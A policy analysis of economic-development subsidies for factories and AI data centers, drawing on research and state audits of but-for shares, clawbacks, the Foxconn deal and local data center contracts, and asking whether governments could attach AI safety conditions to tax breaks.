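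Companies' threats to build elsewhere look more credible for the largest projects, but that does not make the subsidies worth paying. In the clean energy study, 35 of the 50 projects raised state residents' incomes by more than they cost. Bartik's presentation of the report shows that the 12 projects with the highest incentives per job all cost more than they returned, because raising the money for incentives also destroys jobs. A state that lost one of those 12 projects by demanding a costly condition from the company would have come out ahead.

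### What winning does for a county

How much a government should bid for a plant depends on what it gains. *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010) compared counties that won large plants with the losing finalists, as named in *Site Selection* magazine. This is a different use of runner-up counties from Slattery's. Because the company had judged the finalists nearly as good, they give an idea of what would have happened to the winners without the plant. Five years after the opening, existing factories in the winning counties produced about 12 percent more with the same amounts of labor, equipment and materials than those in the losing counties.

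A gain like that would help justify a large subsidy, since the new company does not collect it. But it may not be typical. Patrick reexamined the same kind of plant openings in *Identifying the Local Economic Development Effects of Million Dollar Facilities* (2016), using other ways of choosing comparison counties, and found much smaller effects on the local economy. The disagreement is about whether losing finalists are similar enough to the winner. A county may win because it was already growing faster, in which case the comparison attributes growth to the plant that would have happened anyway.

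Slattery and Zidar (2020), in *Evaluating State and Local Business Tax Incentives*, found that state spending on business incentives ranged from $5 to $216 per resident in 2014. They also made a similar comparison of winning and runner-up counties, using more recent subsidy deals. After a deal, employment in the company's own industry rose by roughly 1,500 jobs in the winning county relative to the runner-up, about as many as the average company had promised. They did not find strong evidence of wider growth in the local economy.

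The promised jobs therefore seem to arrive, but the wider benefits that officials use to justify the cost are doubtful. This weakens the case for data center subsidies, because a battery plant that brings no wider growth still brings its own 1,500 jobs, while a data center may employ a few hundred people or fewer. A data center's main benefit to a county is more likely to be tax revenue, which the incentives give away.

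### Governors who face re-election

Governments sometimes pay for things that do not show up in local incomes. Slattery (2022), in *The Political Economy of Subsidy-Giving*, tested whether subsidy deals win votes. The test compares the change in a sitting governor's vote share in a county that won a company with the change in similar counties in the same state that had been runners-up in other contests. For example, it compares Montgomery County, Alabama, which won a Hyundai plant in 2002, with Lee County, which had lost a Nissan plant to Mississippi during the same governor's term.

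Governors gained 2 to 3 percentage points of the vote in the winning counties. The gain was unrelated to the number of jobs promised. It was 3.6 points for deals announced in an election year and 1.8 points for deals announced at the start of a term. If voters were rewarding actual jobs, one would expect the earlier deals to produce the larger gain, since a plant takes years to open. Deals with very little news coverage had no effect. In a survey that Slattery ran in five states, voters were twice as likely to know how many jobs a company had promised as the size of its subsidy.

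The evidence that governors pay more to get these votes is much weaker than the evidence of the effect on votes. Slattery's slides on the same research estimate that governors who can run again will pay 20 percent more for an average factory than governors barred by term limits. Slattery estimates that each extra vote costs about $770 in public money. But in the main model of the 2022 draft of *Bidding for Firms*, term-limited governors pay about $15 million less for a factory, with a standard error of $16 million, so the true difference could be zero. For service companies, the model estimates that term-limited governors pay more.

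Governors have little political incentive to hold out for stronger conditions. They benefit when the deal is announced, before anyone can know whether the company will keep its promises. Holding out risks losing that announcement and earns little credit, because voters hear little about the terms. If coverage turned hostile, though, a subsidy could hurt the governor. Factories in the period Slattery studied mostly got favorable coverage, but data centers in 2026 often do not.

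### Do states also relax their rules?

Wisconsin's environmental exemptions for Foxconn were part of a single deal. The best evidence on whether states generally relax their rules comes from environmental policy.

Researchers usually track states over many years and test whether the strictness of each state's rules depends on that of its neighbors or economic rivals. They also need to check whether states respond differently to laxer and stricter rivals. In a race to the bottom, a state should loosen its rules when its rivals are laxer, but it has no reason to tighten them when its rivals are stricter.

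*Strategic Interaction and the Determination of Environmental Policy across U.S. States* (Fredriksson and Millimet 2002) measured the strictness of states' environmental policy by what manufacturers spent on pollution control from 1977 to 1994. States responded mainly to strict neighbors, and became stricter themselves. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky 2007) examined how states enforced federal laws on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. States again responded to the states they competed with for investment, but not in the one-sided way that a race to the bottom implies.

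*Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (Woods 2006) reached the opposite conclusion about surface mining. States that enforced their rules more strictly than their competitors tended to relax enforcement toward their competitors' level, but states with laxer enforcement did not tend to tighten theirs. Mining companies can't move a coal seam, but they can choose which one to dig, and coal from neighboring states often competes for the same customers. Enforcement may also be easier to relax than a written standard, because an agency can inspect less often.

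The studies all find that states watch each other, but they differ on where that leads. Similar changes in two states do not prove competition, because officials also copy rules that seem to work, and a federal campaign or a change in public opinion can push many states the same way at once. Federal law also limited how far states could weaken any of these rules, so the studies cannot show what states would have done without that limit.

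### Why a missing condition leaves no trace in this evidence

None of this research measures conditions that governments gave up. Slattery's method estimates the price of a rule by comparing the winning place with the runner-up when only one of them has it. When both have the same rule, the comparison cannot show its price.

In more than 70 percent of the manufacturing deals, the winner and the runner-up either both had a right-to-work law or both lacked one, so Slattery could not estimate what the law was worth to manufacturers. Slattery believes it is worth a lot, because most of the places on manufacturers' shortlists have one. A rule that keeps a state off the shortlist affects where companies go without affecting the size of a winning subsidy.

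An AI safety condition could have the same effect. If developers avoided any state that might require testing of their models, the finalists would all lack such a requirement, and the subsidy data would look the same as if no state had ever considered one. The environmental studies have a similar limit because they rely on differences in how strictly states enforce an existing rule. They can detect a cut in inspections, but not a legislator's decision not to introduce a bill.

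## Audits and studies of data center tax breaks

About half of the companies in the contested deals Slattery studied would have built elsewhere if no state had offered subsidies. If data centers respond as strongly to subsidies, a government that asks for a lot in return for a tax break risks losing the project. Evaluators working for Georgia, Minnesota and Virginia have estimated the share of data center investment that would not have come without the tax break. Their estimates range from 24 to 90 percent, mostly because they used different methods.

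### Georgia's 30 percent

Georgia has exempted data center equipment from sales tax since 2018. In *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, Justice and Shepherd (2025) estimated that the exemption cost the state $474.2 million in fiscal 2025 and accounted for 30 percent of Georgia's data center activity. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' summary, also titled *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), has the same two figures in its January 2026 revision.

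Justice and Shepherd, who work at the University of Georgia, derived the 30 percent as follows:

1. They took the floor space of data centers in every state from a commercial database.
2. They converted floor space into jobs, using the staffing levels that companies reported when they applied for Georgia's exemption.
3. They ran a fixed-effects regression, which looks at changes over time within each place, so that lasting differences such as climate do not distort the result. They also adjusted for electricity rates, wages and the supply of workers.

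The method uses real data on where companies built, but it cannot separate the exemption's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time. Atlanta's data center market grew very quickly after 2020. If Georgia's legislators kept the exemption generous because they expected that growth, the regression counts some of the growth as an effect of the exemption. Justice and Shepherd also give no margin of error in their account of the method, so it is hard to know whether 20 or 40 percent would fit the data nearly as well.

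If the cost divides the same way as the activity, about $332 million of the $474.2 million went to data centers that would have come anyway. The true figure could be higher or lower. Data centers that came for the exemption had the most to save, so they may have bought more servers per square foot than the others and therefore account for more of the cost.

By the same division, Georgia could gain about $290 million a year if it ended the exemption. The state would not collect the full $474.2 million, because the 30 percent that left would pay their sales tax elsewhere. It would also lose the $41.5 million in other state taxes that the auditor credits to them.

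The 30 percent figure also roughly indicates how much Georgia could ask of companies in return for the exemption. A company that dislikes a condition can give up the exemption and pay the tax, and 70 percent of the activity would be in Georgia even then. So the state would lose at most about 30 percent of the activity, and only if the condition cost companies as much as the exemption saves them. If losses rise in proportion to cost, a condition that cost companies a tenth of those savings would drive away about 3 percent.

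The same researchers, Justice and Shepherd (2025), estimated in *Tax Expenditure Evaluation* that the but-for share for Minnesota's exemption fell from 50 percent in 2013 to 24 percent in 2024. They attributed the fall to neighboring states adopting exemptions or loosening their requirements. This explanation is a reason for caution about both states' figures. Once the neighbors have the same exemption, Minnesota's no longer gives it an advantage, but dropping it would put the state at a disadvantage. A regression that measures the advantage may therefore understate what a state would lose by dropping its exemption while its neighbors keep theirs.

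### Where Virginia's 90 percent came from

Georgia's first evaluation, in 2022, put the but-for share at 90 percent. Too few companies had used the exemption for the evaluators to work with Georgia data, so they borrowed the figure from *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), a report by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the audit body of Virginia's legislature.

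JLARC derived the figure from the size of the exemption rather than from observing where companies built. Its contractors at the University of Virginia calculated that the tax data centers saved between fiscal 2010 and 2017, about $400 million, equaled 21 percent of the centers' estimated operating costs over twenty years. Using a scale drawn from Bartik's national research on incentives, they converted that percentage into a likely but-for share of "up to 90 percent." They used the full 90 percent to estimate the exemption's economic benefits.

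The result depends on whether the savings are compared with operating costs or with investment. If $400 million was 21 percent of operating costs, those costs were about $1.9 billion. Companies using the exemption had invested roughly $11.6 billion by 2017, so the $1.9 billion must leave out most of the buildings and servers. The exemption was worth 3.3 percent of investment. A scale based on ordinary businesses may not suit an industry that spends so much more on equipment than on running it.

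The Thomas Jefferson Institute, a Virginia think tank, pointed out that JLARC had assumed the opposite for some other incentives a few months earlier, crediting them with 10 percent of the companies' decisions. JLARC warned that nobody can verify why executives choose a site.

JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) dropped the earlier estimate. Its figure of 90 percent is the share of the industry that uses the exemption. JLARC now says that it is impossible to determine precisely how much the exemption affects companies' decisions. Its evidence that the exemption matters comes from interviews with companies, which benefit from it, and from a comparison of markets. Among the main US data center markets, only California and northern New Jersey lack an exemption, and both markets are small given how close they are to Silicon Valley and Wall Street. But land and electricity are also expensive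 in both, which could explain their small size.

Georgia's 30 percent estimate deserves more weight than Virginia's 90 percent because it is at least based on where data centers were built. It is slightly above Bartik's range for typical incentives and well below the 78 percent for large clean energy plants, although data center tax breaks can be as large as the ones those plants receive. Data centers therefore seem less responsive to subsidies than large factories. However, the estimate covers all kinds of data centers, so it is weak evidence about the gigawatt sites where companies train AI models.

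### Companies that own their data centers and companies that rent

Dany Bahar and Greg Wright's 2026 Brookings summary of their research, *New evidence on data center employment effects*, separates hyperscale sites, which companies like Amazon and Google build for their own use, from colocation sites, where a landlord leases space to other companies. Incentives equal about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale sites and 62 percent in counties with colocation sites. Bahar and Wright have since revised the research with a larger sample.

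Bahar and Wright conclude that power, land and fiber connections, not tax breaks, decide where hyperscale sites go. The 2 percent alone doesn't establish this, because 2 percent of a $10 billion project is $200 million, which could easily settle a choice between two places that can both supply the power. Companies interviewed by JLARC said the exemption tipped the balance between sites with similar costs.

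The Brookings figure of 62 percent is hard to reconcile with Virginia's records, so the direction of the finding is more credible than its size. Colocation companies and their tenants had made 69 percent of the investment in Virginia by 2017, yet the exemption came to only 3.3 percent of all investment. Part of the gap arises because the Brookings figure compares incentives with construction spending, which is a small part of a data center's cost.

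If it is right, the largest AI developers need tax breaks least, so a state would risk little by attaching conditions to theirs. But some AI sites fall between the two types. At Abilene, for example, the builder is a landlord, which may care more about the tax break than an AI developer would.

Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are donors. These companies have little to gain from the conclusions of Bahar and Wright, who find that data centers create fewer jobs than the industry claims and suggest that states target their incentives poorly.

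### How many jobs data centers bring

Counties that get data centers were often already growing faster than others, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of data centers. Brookings instead compares places that got a data center with places where a company announced one and then canceled it, using a sample of about 1,500 facilities and 52 canceled projects. Over the ten years after a first large data center opens, employment rises by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications, which means 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages do not change, and house prices rise by 2 to 5 percent.

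The comparison is fragile because it includes only 52 canceled projects. Companies may also have canceled because of local problems, such as a power shortage, that could hold back other employers there too.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, identified counties that were suitable for data centers long before the current boom, based on terrain where long-distance fiber was cheap to lay and points where a building could connect to it. They then predicted how many large data centers would come to each suitable county from the growth of such centers outside the United States. That growth has little to do with a particular county's economy, so the prediction should be free of companies' preference for growing places.

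The study found that total employment, construction jobs, wages and the number of businesses rose, as did house prices and, later, electricity prices. According to Ma, this study and another found that private employment rose 3.5 to 5 percent within about six years. In a county with 50,000 private-sector jobs, that would be 1,750 to 2,500 jobs, many times the Brookings figure.

The two studies partly count different things, since the larger figure includes construction and every other local business. Good fiber connections may also attract other employers, and Alvarez and colleagues' method would then credit data centers with some of those jobs. There is little disagreement about permanent jobs at the data center itself. Companies told JLARC that a typical building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. That is one worker per 5,000 square feet, compared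 with one per 650 in some distribution centers.

Much larger job totals usually come from input-output models, which also count jobs at suppliers and at the shops where workers spend their wages. These models tend to give higher figures because they ignore the jobs that a project displaces, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026). JLARC's input-output estimate for Virginia is 74,000 jobs a year, 59,000 of which would disappear if companies stopped building data centers.

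The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts estimates the net cost of Georgia's data center tax exemption at $42,646 per job. That estimate counts 8,505 construction-phase jobs and 1,641 operations jobs, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. Counting only the operations jobs raises the cost to about $264,000 per job. In Virginia, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) found that the state's data center exemption cost $223,125 per data center job, compared with $4,189 per job for the state's average incentive.

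### What the exemptions cost, and what states don't report

Good Jobs First found in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year in sales tax through data center tax breaks. The total was about $3.1 billion, including more than $1 billion in Texas and $732 million in Virginia. Justice and Shepherd object that these estimates assume a but-for share of zero, meaning that every data center would have come and paid the tax without the tax break. The figures measure how much companies saved, which is more than the states could have collected.

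In another respect, the total is too low, because 12 of the 32 states that Good Jobs First examined, including Indiana, North Carolina and Utah, did not publish even a total for their losses. A 2026 States Newsroom article about a newer study reported that many states still do not disclose their losses. Estimates can also change quickly. Texas raised its projection for fiscal 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion within 23 months.

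Virginia's experience suggests that poor reporting can hide much of a tax break's cost. In 2019, JLARC warned that some companies reported only the minimum investment they needed to qualify, and that they could stop reporting after about three years. Virginia later required annual reports. Earlier estimates had put the exemption's cost at $80 million to $100 million a year, but JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025) puts it at $1.02 billion for fiscal 2024, or 79 percent of the state's incentive spending. Companies built many new data centers in those years, which explains some of the increase.

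These reporting gaps weaken a state's position when it sets terms. A company knows how much an exemption saves it, but a legislature without reports may think the exemption costs a tenth of the true amount and ask for too little in return.

None of the evaluations found that an exemption pays for itself in state taxes:

| Evaluation | But-for share used | State tax returned per dollar given up |
|---|---|---|
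| JLARC, Virginia, fiscal 2010 to 2017 | 90 percent | 72 cents |
| JLARC, Virginia, 2024 report | Not stated | 48 cents |
| Justice and Shepherd, Minnesota, 2024 | 24 percent | 21 cents |
| Justice and Shepherd, Georgia, fiscal 2025 | 30 percent | 9 cents |

Virginia's estimated return of 72 cents depends on its 90 percent figure. With Georgia's 30 percent, the return would have been about 24 cents. The evaluators also counted different taxes, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

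Georgia's exemption looks better when measured by the size of the economy. Justice and Shepherd estimate that each dollar the state gives up between 2018 and 2030 adds $2.86 to the economy, compared with $1.32 if the state collected the dollar and spent it on public services. In Minnesota the exemption adds 98 cents per dollar, less than the $1.19 from public spending. The difference between the states comes mostly from construction. Justice and Shepherd assume that companies keep building new data centers in Georgia through 2030. In Minnesota the evaluators credited no new construction to the exemption after 2021, but the state still gave up $68.7 million in 2024 because companies kept claiming the exemption for data centers they already had.

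Washington State's exemption for data centers in its three most urban counties is a clearer failure. Its beneficiaries saved $42.4 million between 2023 and 2026 and reported adding 53 well-paid jobs, according to Washington JLARC's *2026 tax preference review* (2026). Companies used it only to refurbish existing buildings, not to build new data centers. Washington JLARC's *Overview* (2026) recommends letting it expire.

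Some economists would not call these exemptions subsidies. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that a server is production equipment, like a machine tool, and that sales tax should fall on consumers. On this view, the $474.2 million in Georgia is tax that the state should not collect.

### Competition and the falling job requirements

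States have often lowered the investment and number of jobs they require for these tax breaks. One third of states with data center incentives lowered their eligibility requirements between 2012 and 2016, according to an industry consultancy that Justice and Shepherd cite. In 2022 Georgia cut the job minimum in its smallest counties from 20 to 5 and the investment minimum there from $100 million to $25 million. But it raised the job minimum from 20 to 25 in counties with more than 50,000 people.

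Competition was at least part of the reason North Carolina and Virginia passed data center tax breaks. In 2009 Apple was considering North Carolina for a data center but then showed more interest in Virginia. North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over thirty years, and Apple chose North Carolina. Virginia had a narrow exemption that required 100 jobs at twice the local average wage, and in 2010 it adopted a broader one, partly to compete with North Carolina. By 2019 Virginia required 50 jobs at one and a half times the local average wage, and since 2020 it has required only 10 jobs in distressed areas.

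But job requirements were also a poor fit for the industry. JLARC calculated that data centers create one job for every $6.3 million invested, so Virginia's minimum investment of $150 million would produce about 24 jobs, half of what the state required. Legislators who lowered the job requirement may have been correcting a mistake as well as responding to competition from other states. By contrast, a company could meet a condition on how it tests its AI models however few people work at the site.

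### Why factory evidence carries over only in part

Data centers create few permanent jobs, which makes them easier for a host government to refuse. When a town loses a car plant, it loses a large payroll, and the governor loses an announcement that voters reward. A town that refuses a data center gives up perhaps 50 permanent jobs per building, plus temporary construction work that employs about 1,500 people per building at its peak.

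Data centers supply 31 percent of local tax revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, and JLARC reports that the money has let the county lower its real estate tax rate. A county that relies this much on data centers will find it hard to impose terms that might make them leave. The revenue varies widely, though, and on $150 million of computer equipment, Virginia localities would collect from $0.4 million to $10.8 million over five years. Counties that collect less have less to lose by insisting on conditions.

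Sales tax exemptions on equipment give states leverage over data centers that they lack over factories. The National Taxpayers Union counts 46 states that either exempt factory machinery automatically or have no sales tax, which leaves nothing to negotiate. Only two states exempt all data centers automatically. The others that offer an exemption can set terms, and because companies replace servers every few years, the exemption stays valuable to them long after the building opens. In Virginia, a company must sign an agreement with the state's development agency and repay the tax if it misses its targets. States would lose this leverage if they treated servers like factory machinery, as the National Taxpayers Union recommends.

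In 2024 JLARC suggested that, since most of the industry claims the exemption, the legislature could change it to address energy, natural resources, historic sites and effects on residents. These are all community conditions, and none covers the AI that companies develop or run in the buildings.

A state that attaches a condition to its tax exemption may lose projects to neighbors that offer the same exemption without the condition. Miklian considers data centers much freer to move than most other projects. But according to Justice and Shepherd, companies first rule out places with a high risk of natural disaster, poor infrastructure or expensive electricity, and usually consider subsidies only once they have a short list.

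Places with power and land ready have an advantage in attracting data centers, and other places have little to bargain with. Some of Virginia's distressed areas lack high-voltage lines or large flat sites, and very few data centers have used the easier tax-break terms the state created for those areas in 2020.

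## What governments ask for and enforce in individual deals

Even a place with electricity and land ready can end up with weak terms. Its officials have to get their terms into a contract, check whether the company keeps them, and act if it doesn't. States have been doing this with factories for more than thirty years.

### Job targets and clawbacks

Factory deals usually set a job target, a number of people the company must employ by a set date. A state can pay the subsidy early and rely on a clawback if the company falls short, or it can hold the money until the company has done the hiring, so there is nothing to recover.

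States adopted clawbacks after cities and states repeatedly sued companies in the 1980s and early 1990s for closing subsidized plants. Peters (1993) found clawbacks in fairly wide use in the main Midwestern grant and loan programs, although states ran them very differently. By 2012 nearly every state program had some protection. *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers* (Mattera, Cafcas and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 238 programs for Good Jobs First and found that 178 had penalties for missed targets and another 41 paid only after the company had delivered.

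Enforcement was less consistent. In 84 of the 178 programs with penalties, officials could waive the penalties or the rules contained exceptions. In 67 programs, companies reported their own results and no agency checked them. Only 14 programs published the names of companies they had penalized. The review is old, and it leaves out most property tax abatements, the main incentive that localities give data centers.

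Mattera and colleagues first tried to measure enforcement directly, but many agencies had no data or would not share it. They suspected that some officials exaggerated how tough they were and that others played it down for fear of hurting the state's "business climate." That fear suggests that competition for investment weakens enforcement, but the evidence is thin because it rests on the researchers' reading of officials' motives.

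The amounts states recover vary widely. Under Armour fell 344 jobs short of the target for a $2 million award, and Maryland collected $4,000 for each missing job, or $1.376 million, according to the Maryland Department of Commerce. North Carolina did worse with Dell. Officials offered the company up to $280 million for a computer plant, and five years later, in 2009, Dell announced that it would close the plant. It repaid about $27.5 million but refused to return an estimated $6 million in state tax credits. Massachusetts expected to get back only $3 million of the $21 million in grants it had paid to Evergreen Solar, a panel maker that shut its factory.

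Companies can also renegotiate before a clawback falls due. By late 2017 Texas had amended 56 of the 164 contracts under its Enterprise Fund, which pays cash grants to close deals. In 2008 Lockheed Martin got its job target cut from 800 to 550, and its grant fell from $5.48 million to $4 million. Paying less for fewer jobs is reasonable, but the state published repayments and not amendments, so residents could not see that the promise had changed.

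A company can meet its job target entirely with hires it would have made anyway. Jensen (2017), in *The effect of economic development incentives and clawback provisions on job creation*, compared companies in Maryland's and Virginia's flagship programs with similar companies outside them, using a method fixed before seeing the data. The programs had essentially no effect on job creation. Excluding companies that had faced clawbacks did not improve the result, which suggests that broken promises were not the main problem. More likely, many companies that kept their promises would have hired the same people without the subsidy.

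Donegan, Lester and Lowe (2018), in *Striking a Balance*, found a similar result for deals in 35 states in which companies promised to create or keep at least 100 jobs. They matched each subsidized workplace with up to five others in the same state, industry and size group. Employment at the subsidized workplaces grew 3.7 percent more slowly than at their matches. Small subsidized workplaces did better than their matches, while those with more than 1,000 employees did much worse. Large companies may have the bargaining power to get subsidies without promising much, though some may also have been closing or merging plants when they applied.

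States seem to find it easy to win a promise to do something a company already planned to do. Similarly, a developer might readily agree to a safety condition that only requires tests it already runs, and the state would gain little beyond seeing the results.

### Foxconn in Wisconsin

In 2017 Wisconsin won a Foxconn display factory that Michigan had offered $3.8 billion to attract. Foxconn was to invest $10 billion and create 13,000 jobs in return for up to $2.85 billion in state tax credits over 15 years. Local incentives and road building brought the possible public cost above $4 billion, according to the State of Wisconsin's *Gov. Evers Announces Renegotiated Foxconn Contract to Save Taxpayers $2.77 Billion* (2021).

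Foxconn then scaled down its plans several times. At the end of 2019 it had fewer than 300 full-time workers in the state (Cushman, 2021, *How Much Smaller is the New Contract Between Wisconsin and Foxconn?*). The Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC), the state's development agency, refused to pay any credits because of the shortfall. By then Tony Evers, a critic of the deal, had defeated the governor who made it. In April 2021 the state and Foxconn agreed on a much smaller contract. The last column below comes from figures that WEDC (2025) verified.

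| | 2017 contract | 2021 contract | Achieved by end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 13,000 | 1,454 | 1,242 |
| Investment | $10 billion | $672 million | $717 million |
| State tax credits | Up to $2.85 billion | Up to $80 million | $62.9 million earned |
| Credits per job | $219,000 | $55,000 | $51,000 |

Wisconsin clawed nothing back from Foxconn because it had not paid the company anything. WPR reported that Foxconn first qualified for state credits in late 2021. Most of the $2.77 billion that Evers claimed to have saved is money the state would have owed only if the jobs had come. WEDC kept checking Foxconn's job numbers under the new contract. Foxconn needed 747 eligible jobs at the end of 2021 to earn any credits for that year, and it had 768. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau confirmed in *Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Program* (2022) that WEDC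 had verified the credits properly.

The village of Mount Pleasant and Racine County took a larger risk because they borrowed money for land and infrastructure before the factory existed, and they asked for guarantees in return. According to Racine County, Foxconn advanced $60 million, accepted special charges of about $7.3 million a year, and promised that its campus would have a taxable value of at least $1.4 billion from 2023 through 2047. An affiliate also guaranteed part of the debt, starting at $135 million. The campus has fallen far short of the promised value, and Foxconn has paid the village nearly $30 million to make up the difference (Conquest-Ware 2026, *Foxconn Paid Mount Pleasant $15 Million Make-Up Fee in 2025*).

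Much of the land has since gone to data centers. In 2023 the village agreed to sell Microsoft 315 acres that it had pledged to Foxconn, and Foxconn gave up its rights in exchange for the sale price, a partial refund of its $60 million. Microsoft later took on about 1,000 acres of the land meant for Foxconn and gave a $1.4 billion value guarantee of its own, according to WPR.

Despite heavy bidding, Wisconsin tied payment to jobs and a village got a thirty-year guarantee. Foxconn gave up little by accepting those terms as long as it expected to build the factory, and the terms protected only money. Wisconsin could withhold a tax credit, but it could not withhold the environmental exemptions in the same way, because a company uses those while it builds, before anyone knows how many people it will hire. Similarly, a company benefits from a sales tax exemption on servers when it buys them, so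 a state would have to recover the money to enforce a promise about later conduct.

### How companies bargain over data centers

Data center companies often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Sociologist Eric Bonds and student Viktor Newby sent records requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data center and found at least one such agreement in 25 of 31, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Uphaus reported in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* that agreements around Fredericksburg often cover a project's size, its energy and water needs, and sometimes the company's name.

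Deal terms can stay secret after negotiations end. Google bought 312 acres in Botetourt County, Virginia, and the regional water authority approved two agreements to supply the site. When a local news outlet asked for the contracts, the authority blacked out the amount of water (WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026)). The Dalles, Oregon, also redacted water quantities as trade secrets.

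Companies have ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as keeping land prices down. But secrecy also weakens the host government's bargaining position, because residents can't press officials to ask for more and officials in competing places can't share what they know about the deals. Legislators in New York, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois have introduced bills to ban nondisclosure agreements in development deals, but none had passed when the AI Now Institute reviewed them.

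Some companies sign deals through subsidiaries with uninformative names. The City of El Paso, for example, granted an 80 percent property tax abatement to "Wurldwide LLC." When a builder applies before finding a tenant, even the builder may not know whose AI will run in the data center.

Companies also pursue permits at several sites at once, expecting some to fail, so that they can move on quickly if one place objects, according to Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires*, an advocacy guide to stopping or slowing data centers. The guide does not count how often this happens. Neighboring localities can also compete with each other. JLARC found that some Virginia localities have greatly reduced their tax rates on computer equipment to attract data centers.

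Jordan and Stoll (2025), in *Local Governments are Learning How to Negotiate With Data Center Developers*, think local governments have more power than they realize, because developers are racing to bring new capacity online. How much power they have can depend on the stage of the deal. A company with five candidate sites can easily give up one early on. After it has spent a year arranging power and permits at one of them, starting again elsewhere would take time it may not have.

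A local government can use that power only when it has discretion over a project, which by-right zoning removes. Harrisonburg, Virginia, has moved from by-right approval to special permits, which involve public hearings. Wyoming, by contrast, has exempted certain large facilities in existing industrial parks from its siting certification.

### Two contracts in West Texas

Abilene's development corporation worked for four years to attract a large investor. The deals it helped arrange for the Stargate site included the first tax abatements the city and Taylor County had granted in more than a decade, according to the Texas Economic Development Council (2025). The city's abatement is the 85 percent discount, and in return the city expects at least 50 jobs in each of eight buildings. Even after the abatement, Develop Abilene (2025) estimates that the site will pay Taylor County $18 million a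 year for 20 years, equal to a quarter of the county's current property tax budget. That estimate comes from a promoter of the project, but if it is roughly right, the county will find it hard to threaten the site later.

Crusoe, which built the Abilene buildings, made a second deal in June 2026 with nearby Haskell County. The county abated all of its property taxes for ten years on each phase, except for the part that repays county debt. But in each of the first ten years, Crusoe's subsidiary must make a payment in lieu of taxes of $10 million or a quarter of the county tax on the buildings, whichever is greater. At a tax rate of 1 percent, for example, the tax on a $1 billion first phase would be $10 million, so the payment would cancel the abatement unless the company built more than that.

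The county also gets $10 million for emergency and public services in the first year and up to $1.5 million for four sheriff's deputies, their vehicles and a radio tower. For each phase with an abatement, it gets $600,000 a year for local causes.

The job target is 50 full-time workers, however many data centers the company builds, and contractors' employees count. Missing the target is not a breach, but it raises the annual payment in proportion to the shortfall. If the payment is $10 million, each missing job adds $200,000, fifty times what Maryland charged Under Armour. The company can pay more instead of meeting the target for no more than two years in a row.

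Haskell County gave up more in flexibility than in money. The company alone decides whether to build each phase. Until the end of 2030, it can withdraw without liability, losing only the $10 million emergency payment, so it can hold Haskell as a backup while it pursues other sites. The abatement also covers replacement servers, so the county can't use each replacement to seek new terms while the abatement lasts.

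Under the agreement, the company must operate the site continuously to keep its tax abatement, but interruptions caused by regulators do not count against it. If a state or federal agency halted work there over AI safety, the company would keep the abatement and still owe the county its annual payment.

### Tucson, Lancaster and Cheyenne

Project Blue was the code name for a proposed $3.6 billion Amazon campus on the southern edge of Tucson, Arizona. Amazon negotiated in private for two years, according to Local Progress. Residents objected to the secrecy, the campus's water use, and the risk that its power costs would be added to their bills. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously to oppose the project.

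The vote did not end the project. In 2026 its backers were arranging a long-term supply deal with Tucson Electric Power that would protect other customers, pay for grid upgrades and add cleaner electricity, according to *How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers* in Issues in Science and Technology. Pima County, despite its own nondisclosure agreement, published answers to residents' questions about noise, traffic, wastewater and tax revenue. By refusing, the city avoided endorsing a project its residents disliked, but this left it without a contract, so any terms for the campus will come mainly from the county, the utility and state regulators.

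Lancaster, Pennsylvania, obtained a fuller set of terms through a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises specific local benefits, usually in return for support or approval. The developer agreed to use clean energy, limit noise and cap its water use. It will also pay into two community funds of $10 million each and plan for closing the site and disposing of old electronics. A complaints process and public reports should help residents notice breaches. The city's options for responding to a breach depend on the penalties, which Issues in Science and Technology does not describe.

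Cheyenne, Wyoming, has 21 data centers, and in April 2026 Microsoft announced plans to buy about 3,200 acres for another. State and local officials had courted the industry for years, and the state exempts qualifying equipment from sales tax. The most demanding term came from the electric utility, which makes very large customers bring or pay for the power and grid upgrades they need. Companies have still kept coming. The city's revenue rose 31 percent from building permits and 48 percent from electricity franchise fees, according to its 2025 budget update. Places without Cheyenne's land, power and fiber are unlikely to get the same result.

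Other places have settled for money. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the data center company QTS will pay up to $18 million into a city fund over 20 years, which is at most 2.4 percent of its investment of at least $750 million. In Walczak's model facility, a sales tax exemption saves more than twice that share in the first year. New Albany, Ohio, tied a tax abatement to grants for an arboretum, science education and a community center.

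### Terms about the AI itself

All the terms in these deals are community conditions, covering jobs, payments, water, noise, electricity, public reporting and the closing of the site. None of the terms that Issues in Science and Technology describes, from about ten places, requires a developer to test its models or restricts who may use the computers. Some local agreements could still include such a term, because the article is about land, water, power and money, and many contracts are secret.

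Competition is a poor explanation for the gap in several of these cases. In Barber County, Kansas, residents drew up questions about a proposed Google campus, covering schools, parks, noise, light, internships, emergency services, daycare and what would happen to obsolete buildings. Asking about AI safety too would not have driven Google away, so fear of losing the project does not explain its absence from the list. Tucson's council was willing to lose Project Blue, and the reported objections were about secrecy, water and electricity bills.

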